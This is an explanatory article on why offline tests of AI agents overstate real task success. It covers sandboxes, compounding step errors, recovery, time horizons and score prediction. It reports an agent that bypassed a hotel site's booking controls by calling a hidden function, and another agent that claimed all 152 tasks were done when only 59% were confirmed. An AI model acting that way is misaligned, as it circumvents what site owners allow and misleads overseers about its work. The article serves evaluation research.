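# Why offline capability scores overstate end-to-end success for acting agents

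## What offline scores measure and what end-to-end success requires

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, reading the results and acting again. People use agents to repair software, fill in forms, book travel and look for weaknesses in computer networks. Before anyone relies on an agent, its developers mostly test it outside the system where it will work. They test it on one skill at a time, on recordings of what people did, or in an isolated copy of that system. The results of these tests are called offline scores. The person who delegates a task needs end-to-end success, which means the whole task finished to that person's standard. Agents often do worse than their offline scores suggest, although some scores are too low. The size of the error depends on what the test left out.

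### The loop and the scaffold

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, has a typical loop, which Bolin described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The scaffold combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may come after hundreds of tool requests. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter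 version.

Other scaffolds add stages. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant memories, proposes an action, checks it, carries it out and updates its memory. Some agents write a plan at the start and revise it as results arrive, while others decide one step at a time.

Each action changes what the agent encounters next, so reading feedback matters as much as choosing actions. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fifteen open-weight models. In twelve simulated errands, the first operation that changed anything, such as a booking, returned an ambiguous reply. When the operation had not gone through, the agents finished 14 of 180 runs, compared with 70 of 180 when the same tasks gave clear replies. In most of the runs that reached the ambiguous reply, the agent managed neither to check what had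 happened nor to try again.

An offline score therefore describes the model together with the setup in which it was tested. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and scaffold together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, add the environment, the grader and the computing budget. They compare a controlled test to a wind tunnel, where the measurements are sound but hold only for the conditions in the tunnel. In experiments for Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, differed by 6 percentage points between the least and most generous allocations of computing resources.

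### One train ticket, tested four ways

A user might ask an agent to book a refundable return train ticket for one adult, on two named dates, for no more than a fixed sum. The agent has to find suitable trains, pick a fare that allows refunds, check the full price, enter the passenger's details, pay, and confirm that the railway has issued the ticket. A tester can score the agent at four points in this task.

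A component test isolates one skill. The tester might show the model a picture of the booking page and ask where the search button is, or describe a booking tool and see whether the model fills in the stations and dates correctly. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard is a well-known test of tool use. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent research, it judges whether the model's call is correct by matching the call's structure. These tests don't book a real trip, so a wrong date only loses the model one mark.

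A recorded-data test scores an agent against a recording of a person doing the task. *Mind2Web* (2023) set the pattern for websites; its sample tasks include booking a round-trip flight from New York to London for under $800. The agent sees a stored page and the steps so far and predicts the next action, which the grader compares with what the person did. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that this cuts the feedback loop. If the agent wrongly chooses a non-refundable fare, it loses credit for one step, and the recording then continues from the person's correct choice. An agent that enters the return date before the outward date may also lose credit, although the ticket can be booked in either order.

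A sandbox restores the loop by letting the agent act in an isolated copy or simulation, where its actions have effects but don't change the real world. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) uses six mock websites, one of which sells rail tickets. One task is to buy a Moscow–St Petersburg ticket for one passenger on the economy tariff. The mock site logs every meaningful event, and a program checks the log against seven conditions: the two cities, the date, the train, the tariff, the basket and the payment. An agent that meets every condition except the tariff scores zero.

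Sandboxes can be demanding. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes a decoy, a fast train to the right city on the right day that leaves from the wrong place. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) simulates business workflows and passes an agent only if the final database exactly matches the expected one, so accidentally buying a second ticket would count as failure. But an agent in a sandbox meets only what someone has built into it. Emelyanov and colleagues state that their mock sites leave out defences against bots, real payment systems and content that changes over time.

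All of that comes back in the live environment, where the agent may not even get access to the site. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) examined merchants' websites instead of agents. One of its examples, a round trip for at most $200, refundable in full within 24 hours, is close to the ticket here. At 43% of 35 travel sites, automated visitors that openly identified themselves could not read the home page. The team assessed four large merchants in full, and each left either the total price or a refund term undetermined. Even a perfectly skilled agent could not have confirmed from those pages that it was buying what its user had asked for.

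*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 144 live platforms and, for safety, blocked only the last request, which would have placed the order or submitted the form. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, though developers have since released much stronger models. Because the blocked request never reaches the merchant, even this test can't show whether an order, such as a ticket, would have arrived.

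Real sites can also be deceptive, but sandboxes seldom simulate this. In *ScamWorld* (2026), an exception, six models finished nearly all their tasks on copies of legitimate websites but fell for the fraud on scam websites in 11% to 35% of cases.

### Three inferences inside "overstate"

Using an offline score to predict end-to-end success may rely on any of three assumptions: that an agent that can do the parts of a task can complete the whole, that success in a sandbox will carry over to a live environment, or that a person will accept a result that passes an automatic grader. Any one of these can be wrong while the others hold, and each needs different evidence.

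To test whether skill at components carries over to the whole task, the tester should keep the environment fixed. If an agent finds buttons, fills in tool calls and writes plans well but seldom finishes a booking in the same sandbox, differences between the sandbox and the real web cannot be the cause. The agent either fails to combine these skills or lacks one that nobody tested, such as noticing and repairing a failed step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and concluded that competence at sub-skills does not reliably add up to success on whole tasks. For example, models choose a single function well but do markedly worse when they must keep track of a situation over several turns or decide whether to call a function at all. Part of the reason is that small chances of error accumulate over many steps.

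Measuring how much performance changes between a sandbox and a live environment requires running the same agent, with the same scaffold and budget, on the same tasks in both. Such tests are too rare. Zhang and colleagues compare their low live scores with the same models' much higher scores on established sandbox benchmarks, but the tasks differ as well as the environments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the live web. As de Valois-Franklin and colleagues observe, a run on a live site may also fail because of the agent's own limits, because the site blocked it, or because the page left out terms it needed, and the result alone does not show which. The task fails for the user whatever the cause, but the cause matters when assessing the model's ability, because a blocked agent may be perfectly competent.

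A recorded-data score depends on both of these inferences at once, since it credits single steps and takes them from frozen pages.

An automatic grader, the program or model that decides success, can pass a run whose result is not acceptable. The best check is to have qualified people review runs that the grader has passed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) documents a run that shows what they might find. The task was to choose a suite on a hotel website and stop at the checkout page. The agent reached that page and received full marks, but it got there by leaving the ordinary booking controls, inspecting the site's code and calling a hidden function directly. Many hotels, and some guests, would object. The agent's own closing message is a less reliable guide than most graders. In tests by Emelyanov and colleagues, one agent declared all 152 tasks finished, but the event log confirmed only 59% of them.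 This is why Anthropic separates what an agent writes from the outcome. An agent can say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Scores can also understate what an agent can do. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. A researcher at Anthropic then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive scaffold. The same model failed a simulated flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. On live sites, ClawBench's automatic judge was slightly stricter than human reviewers, passing 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts where the reviewers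 passed 34.6%. Expert corrections can therefore raise or lower a score, and the direction is unknown until someone counts them.

### One success or every success

A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that books the right ticket today may fail on the same request tomorrow. Testers summarise repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent books the right ticket in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%.

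*τ-bench* (2024), a simulation of customer service in shops and airlines, introduced pass^k because a service desk has to treat every customer correctly. Pass@k suits work where a reliable check, such as a test suite for code, can pick out the good attempt. On one group of 48 tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was right at least once in three attempts on 54% of tasks (pass@3) and right all three times on 31% (pass^3).

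Both measures assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the usual formulas are valid under this condition. The assumption suits a sandbox, where a tester can reset a mock railway site after each run. On the real site, a failed first attempt may have bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, and a successful second attempt does not recover the money.

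### Why developers test offline

Offline tests are cheap and quick. A complete run of Emelyanov and colleagues' 152 tasks cost between about $3 and $76 where they report a price, and no agent averaged more than eight minutes a task. A team can afford to repeat such a test whenever it changes the model or the scaffold, and the agent's mistakes don't harm customers. Monitoring an agent in real use gives better evidence of how it performs, but according to Anthropic's guide, problems reach users before the team detects them.

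Offline tests are also repeatable, unlike live tests. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), where agents configure software for deployment, every run starts in a fresh isolated container. After each run, the testers dismantle the environment, copy only the files that the task allows into a clean one, and grade them there, so a temporary fix left running earns no credit. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested agents on the live web and had to change its tasks. From one set of 643 tasks, it removed 107 that were outdated or that no agent could complete from the test network, and it moved the dates of 64 hotel and flight searches forward by three years. From another set, it dropped nine websites that blocked access. The paper notes that its results are therefore not comparable with results on the full sets, and the web will have changed again by the time anyone repeats the tests.

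The remaining reason is safety. Li and colleagues list risk and privacy, along with cost, among the obstacles to practising in the real world, and even ClawBench excludes tasks that need a real payment unless the payment can be safely intercepted. Safety matters most when the ability being tested is itself dangerous. Nobody can responsibly let an agent attack a working hospital network to learn whether it would succeed, so judgements about such abilities rely heavily on offline scores. Yet the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, found that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

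## How success on single steps combines into success on a task

Offline scores overstate end-to-end success partly because a component score describes one step, while a delegated task may contain dozens. Under the simplest assumptions, an agent that gets nine steps in ten right finishes only about one 32-step task in thirty. Those assumptions seldom hold exactly, and relaxing them one at a time gives completion rates anywhere from 3% to 97%.

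### The basic model

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get every step right, and each step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of how the other steps turn out. The chance of completing the whole task is then p^n. If booking a train ticket takes 32 clicks, entries and checks, an agent with p = 0.99 succeeds 72.5% of the time. With p = 0.95 it succeeds 19% of the time, and with p = 0.90, 3.4%.

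*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for task length. At a success rate of s, an agent can complete tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps when p = 0.99, 138 when p = 0.995 and 693 when p = 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the task length, though the gain would look like stagnation on a test of single steps. A component score close to 100% therefore overstates success on a long task, and a small rise in that score understates the improvement.

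Without the assumption of independence, the component score p gives only a range for the chance of completing all n steps. That chance is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that expression is negative. For 32 steps, it is between 68% and 99% when p = 0.99, but it could be anywhere from zero to 90% when p = 0.90.

### Which tasks the errors fall on

Suppose half of the tasks are easy for the agent, with p = 1 at every step, and half are hard, with p = 0.8. The average step score is still 0.90, but the agent now completes about 50% of tasks, instead of the 3.4% it completes when p = 0.9 at every step. It finishes all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, since 0.8^32 is less than one in a thousand. Most of its errors occur on tasks it has already failed, so they don't lower the success rate further.

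For a given average p, differences between tasks always raise the average of p^n. Differences between the steps of a single task lower its success rate instead. If every task consists of 16 steps that always succeed and 16 steps at p = 0.8, the average is again 0.90, but success falls slightly, to 2.8%. If a tester reports only the average step score, readers can't tell whether the success rate is 50% or 2.8%.

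Real tasks differ a good deal, even when they take people about the same time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

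### Recovery, opponents and second attempts

In the basic model, every error is final, but a competent agent notices and repairs some of its errors. Suppose the agent notices an error with probability d and then gets one retry, which succeeds with the same probability p as the first attempt. The probability of completing a step becomes p' = p + (1 − p)dp. With p = 0.90 and d = 0.8, p' is 0.972, and the success rate over 32 steps rises from 3.4% to about 40%.

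Noticing errors matters more here than repeated retries. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate only from 40% to 49%, because the agent never retries the errors it misses. If it noticed every error and could retry each one once, it would succeed 72.5% of the time.

An agent may also "correct" a step that was right. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that asking a model to reconsider its answers can spoil correct ones, so a tester should count both the errors repaired and the right answers lost. If f is the chance that the agent needlessly redoes a correct step, the formula becomes p' = p + p(1 − p)(d − f). Checking helps only when d exceeds f. If the agent redoes one correct step in ten, the 40% falls to 30%, and even that assumes that repeating a step is harmless, which is not true of a payment.

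Measured recovery can be far below 80%. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined ordinary runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and used a stronger model to mark its errors. At least one error appeared in 79% of runs on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and in 96% of runs on a later version of τ-bench. The model repaired only 19% of its erroneous steps. In the 32-step example, that repair rate would raise success from 3.4% to less than 7%. Larger models probably do better, but a test that stops at the first error cannot measure how much better.

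Some tasks also have opponents, such as the defenders of a computer network that an agent is attacking. If they have a 2% chance of catching and expelling the agent at each step, even a flawless agent gets through 32 steps only 52% of the time. The agent that had a 40% chance of success now has a 21% chance. Each retry gives the defenders another opportunity to notice the agent. If retries carry the same 2% risk, its chance of success falls to about 20%, and it would fall further if failed actions attracted more attention than successful ones.

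| Chance of completing 32 steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 72.5% | 19% | 3.4% |
| One retry per step, agent notices 80% of errors | 94% | 68% | 40% |
| The same, with a 2% risk of expulsion at each step | 49% | 36% | 21% |

Restarting the whole task can have an even larger effect. An agent with a 3.4% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This high pass@100 matters for an attacker who can try many targets and needs only one. But the calculation assumes that failures have no consequences and that attempts are independent. When half the tasks are easy and half are hard, as in the earlier example, 100 attempts raise success only from 50% to 54%, because the agent had already solved the easy tasks and has less than an 8% chance of solving each hard one in 100 attempts. If defenders learn from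 a failed attack, later attempts may be less likely to succeed than the first.

### Errors lead to unfamiliar situations

The recovery formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first try. Robotics researchers had reason to doubt this long before language models could act. In imitation learning, a program learns from recordings of an expert's choices. As long as it copies the expert correctly, it meets only situations that resemble the recordings. After one mistake, it may reach a situation that no recording contains, where it is more likely to make another. For example, if a car's training data came from a driver who never left the middle of the road, the data doesn't show how to steer back from the verge. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the program meets in use.

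*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell for a program that imitates an expert. If the program chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and each step costs at most one unit, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. T is squared because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can then spoil up to T further steps.

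With T = 32 and ε = 0.01, a program whose mistakes had no consequences would make 0.32 mistakes per run on average. If the first mistake made every later step wrong too, the average would be 4.8, fifteen times as many. The general bound is 10.2. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that for some problems the average number of mistakes does grow with the square of the run's length. But this is the worst case, and the average is lower for many problems.

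These bounds count mistakes, whereas p^n is the probability of making none. If the first mistake makes the task fail, later mistakes don't change the outcome. Distribution shift lowers success when the agent could still have recovered, because it makes errors harder to notice and retries less likely to work. A test on recorded data measures neither effect, because it returns the agent to the expert's path after every step.

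As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects data from the situations the program reaches when it acts by itself. The program first trains on the expert's recordings and then acts. The expert marks the right action for each situation it reached, including those it reached by mistake. These examples are added to the earlier ones, the program trains again on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger worked better than previous methods.

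After enough rounds, the bound on the extra cost falls to uTε plus a constant, where T is the length of the task, ε is the best achievable error rate in the situations that the learner's own actions produce, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small, and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of T². If nobody could repair the damage, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. For example, an agent that selects the wrong date on a railway site can easily change it, so u is small for that error, but practice in recovering no longer helps once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

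### Step accuracy changes during a task

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant in language models. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. At a constant p of 0.99, success would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

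Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer, or because the models' own earlier errors misled them. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, many models were still less accurate than at the start, although the largest ones had nearly overcome this problem. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were, and increasing model size did not fix this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. It may occur because a model that predicts likely continuations follows a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

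The most important qualification, from the same paper, is that Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every previous answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the models had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success on the task instead of a likely continuation, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh. A separate test measured how many steps of addition models could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply roughly one error in 10,000 steps. However, the task is very simple and involves no action that changes anything.

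Reasoning does not make p constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested models on chains of small calculations that they had shown they could do, with each result feeding into the next. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps opened a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. The corresponding fall for gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, was 31.5 percentage points, measured on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

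Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Zhao then gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, and the error rate returned to the level of a short task. The tasks were sums rather than work on a website, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows that an accurate component test can still give too high a p, because the agent performs the step better alone than as part of a longer task.

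### Time horizons and the half-life

Outside such experiments, nobody can say exactly how many steps a task contains. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as recognising which of four files is a shell script, took seconds, and the longest took many hours. The team timed professionals on most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve relating the agent's success rate to human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can keep working.

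Between 2019 and early 2025, the length of task that agents could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every seven months. The length they could complete with 80% reliability was four to six times shorter.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord found that the simplest model in survival analysis fitted these data about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. This failure rate is called the hazard. When it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. The model is p^n with minutes in place of steps. If length is counted in steps instead, a half-life of 32 steps corresponds to a p of about 0.979.

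Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents at the time recovered poorly from their mistakes. Human success declined more slowly, from 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half to just above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would have reduced it to about 6%.

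Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) drops the assumption of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rises over time if the parameter k is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. He estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks instead of 25%, but its 99% horizon would shrink from 52 seconds to about three. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon twenty times higher. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, although much useful work requires that reliability.

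However, the hazard may only appear to decline, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In the example with half easy and half hard tasks, the agent fails at the first step in 10% of tasks, but at the eleventh step in only 1.9% of the tasks that reach it. The rate falls because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, while its chance of failure per step on any given task stays the same. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao later proved that a constant, falling or rising hazard within each task can often produce exactly the same METR horizon curve.

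Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. In METR's data, Zhao found no evidence that the hazard falls as an agent progresses. For the five strongest models in the older data set, the results suggested a rising hazard. This interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, an assumption that failed in Zhao's experiment with sums.

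Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated this relationship on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A half-life summarises an agent's results on one set of tasks but is a poor basis for estimating the chance that a particular step will fail.

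### Do errors have to compound fatally?

A popular argument holds that language-model agents can never do long tasks, because any chance of error at each step drives success towards zero. It assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues associate these assumptions with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If both hold, success does approach zero as tasks get longer for any fixed step accuracy p below 1, but the decline can be slow. At p = 0.9999, an agent would still have a 50% chance of completing a task of almost 7,000 steps.

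The second assumption is the weaker one. Suppose an agent with p = 0.90 divides its 32 steps into four blocks of eight, checks the result of each block perfectly, and may attempt each block up to five times. It completes the task 78% of the time. With five attempts at the whole task, which allow the same maximum number of steps, it would succeed only 16% of the time. The agent's step accuracy is the same in both cases, and the gain comes from keeping the work that has passed the check. This depends on having a reliable check and being able to undo a failed block.

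In software work, an agent can find errors by running tests and undo them by restoring an earlier version of the code. Agents have also become better at using feedback. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and attributed 12 of 31 GPT-4 failures to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1, a later model that reasons before it answers. They attributed more failures to giving up too early for o1 (16) than for GPT-4 (8), although o1 was failing on harder tasks.

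Horizons have since grown well beyond what we would expect if errors compounded fatally. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite contained few tasks that were long enough. METR called measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. The upward trend is much more certain than the exact lengths. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

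METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that progress continued exponentially on some abilities, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that the models designed for them useful. This weakness fits the arithmetic of checkpoints, because dividing a task into blocks helps an agent little if it can't tell whether an intermediate result is good. Training may explain the weakness equally well, since developers can more easily reward success that a program can verify.

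Other results show that compounding is still a practical problem for many models. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks in four ranges of length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Under p^n, it should then succeed on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to agents that persist in an error once they have made it, but p^n already counts a run as failed at its first unrepaired error, so each part of the longer tasks must also have been harder. DeepSeek V3 failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones, which suggests the same.

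The average success rate of all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on very long ones. A constant failure rate cannot produce that levelling off. The average hides a split between three models that still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks and others that had declined much further. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It predicts that runs will either go well or go badly wrong, with no reliable way yet to tell which in advance. This is harder to plan for than a steady decline when someone delegates a single long task.

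### When a component score is an upper bound

An agent cannot finish a task more often than it gets through a step the task requires, because every successful run includes a success at that step. This holds even if the steps are not independent and p is not constant. For example, an agent that enters valid payment details in 60% of bookings will buy the right ticket in at most 60% of them, however well it does everything else. If several steps are necessary, the task success rate can be no higher than the lowest success rate among them.

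The limit may be far above the real result, so a high component score doesn't rule out a low success rate on the whole task. Albayaydh and colleagues cite TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips of several days under many constraints. GPT-4 satisfied all the constraints in 0.6% of plans, though it satisfied individual constraints far more often. Later systems that added external programs to verify the plans reached about 65%. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models were much more accurate at looking up numbers alone, or adding them alone, than at doing both in turn.

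To use a low score as an upper limit, the tester has to know that the test is no harder than the step is during the task. If the test is easier, as Zhao's short tasks were, the limit still holds but is looser. A component test can be harder because it usually allows one attempt and gives no feedback, while an agent at work may see an error message and try again. In the recovery example, an agent that scores 90% on a single attempt gets past the step 97.2% of the time, so 90% is not an upper limit. A poor scaffold, an unclear instruction or too small a computing budget can lower a test score in the same way.

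The other is that the step is necessary. Testers can easily get this wrong because they tend to choose the steps a person would take. Suppose an agent finds the search button on a railway's booking page in only 40% of attempts. If it can also open the results directly through a web address, and this works 70% of the time independently of the first method, it reaches the results in 82% of cases by trying the second method whenever the first fails. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent reached a hotel's checkout page through a hidden function, so its skill with the ordinary booking controls did not limit it. Similarly, an attacker who cannot write a new exploit may be able to use a stolen password. Before treating a low component score as evidence that an agent cannot do a task, a tester has to look for other ways of doing it, including ways no person would think of trying.

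## How well component scores predict agent performance

Researchers can test the link between component scores and whole tasks by running the same models on both and comparing the results. Component scores are often good predictors of which of two models will do better as an agent. Predicting what share of tasks a given model will complete also requires data from earlier agent runs, and even then the predictions don't account for large differences in how models act.

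### A hundred questions in place of an agent test

Testing one model on an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, looked for a cheap substitute. They took the results of 14 models on four agent benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in real software; a variant with screenshots; SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and other tools. They also ran the models on 19 cheaper benchmarks that test separate skills with short, self-contained questions.

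For each agent benchmark, Song and colleagues' method chooses 100 of about 44,000 questions that are cheap to run. It favours questions on which models' results correlate with their agent scores, then fits a formula that turns a model's 100 results into a predicted agent score. To test the method on unfamiliar models, they left out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing score. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. A second formula, using the same questions, picked the better of two models 84% of the time. Both cost less than 1% as much as running the agents.

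A question can predict an agent's performance well without resembling anything the agent does. Repairing code in SWE-Bench Verified involves no images, yet 63 of the 100 questions selected to predict performance on it came from visual puzzles and tests of understanding web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding questions, so those questions did little to separate strong models from weak ones. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the only one of the 19 benchmarks that covers tool calls, supplied at most 12 questions for any agent benchmark and none for SWT-Bench.

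### Right order, wrong rate

In the earlier 32-step example without recovery, agents that got 90%, 95% and 99% of single steps right completed about 3%, 19% and 73% of tasks. The step scores rank the agents correctly but overstate their task success by 26 to 87 percentage points. Any score that is higher for better agents will rank them correctly, even if it is a poor estimate of their success rates.

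Converting a ranking into success rates requires running agents. If harder tasks lowered every agent's success rate by 20 points, the ranking could stay the same while the predicted rates became 20 points too high. The weights in the PACE formula come from the other 13 models' agent scores, so the formula already reflects how hard the agent benchmark is. Its small error therefore doesn't show that component scores are close to success rates. All the agents ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, and Song and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with other scaffolds.

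Predictions can also have a small average error but rank the models poorly. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated. On SWT-Bench, the PACE predictions were off by 5.1 points, with a rank correlation of 0.89. On SWE-Bench Verified, they were off by 2.1 points, but the correlation was only 0.67. A standard statistical method that the team tried for comparison was off by 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.15. This is probably because the models' scores on that benchmark are close together, so any guess near the average has a small error.

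*Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability on coding benchmarks as the sum of one number for the model and one for the scaffold, with no term for how well the two suit each other. If that held generally, a developer could measure a scaffold with a few models and apply the result to the rest, which would reduce the number of new runs.

### Predicting success question by question

A user can't be sure from an average, even an accurate one, whether a model will succeed at a particular task. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) predicts results on individual questions, using a method called ADeLe. The method has 18 scales of difficulty, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the amount of work a question involves. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale,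 from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For each of 15 models, a program then learned to use these ratings, and a measure of how easy each answer was to guess, to predict which questions the model would get right.

When the training data included other questions from the same tasks, the program gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 81% for tasks missing from the training data and 75% when whole benchmarks were missing. The predicted probabilities also stayed close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about one point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title, the loss of accuracy on new benchmarks came mainly from models that reason before answering, the kind behind today's leading agents.

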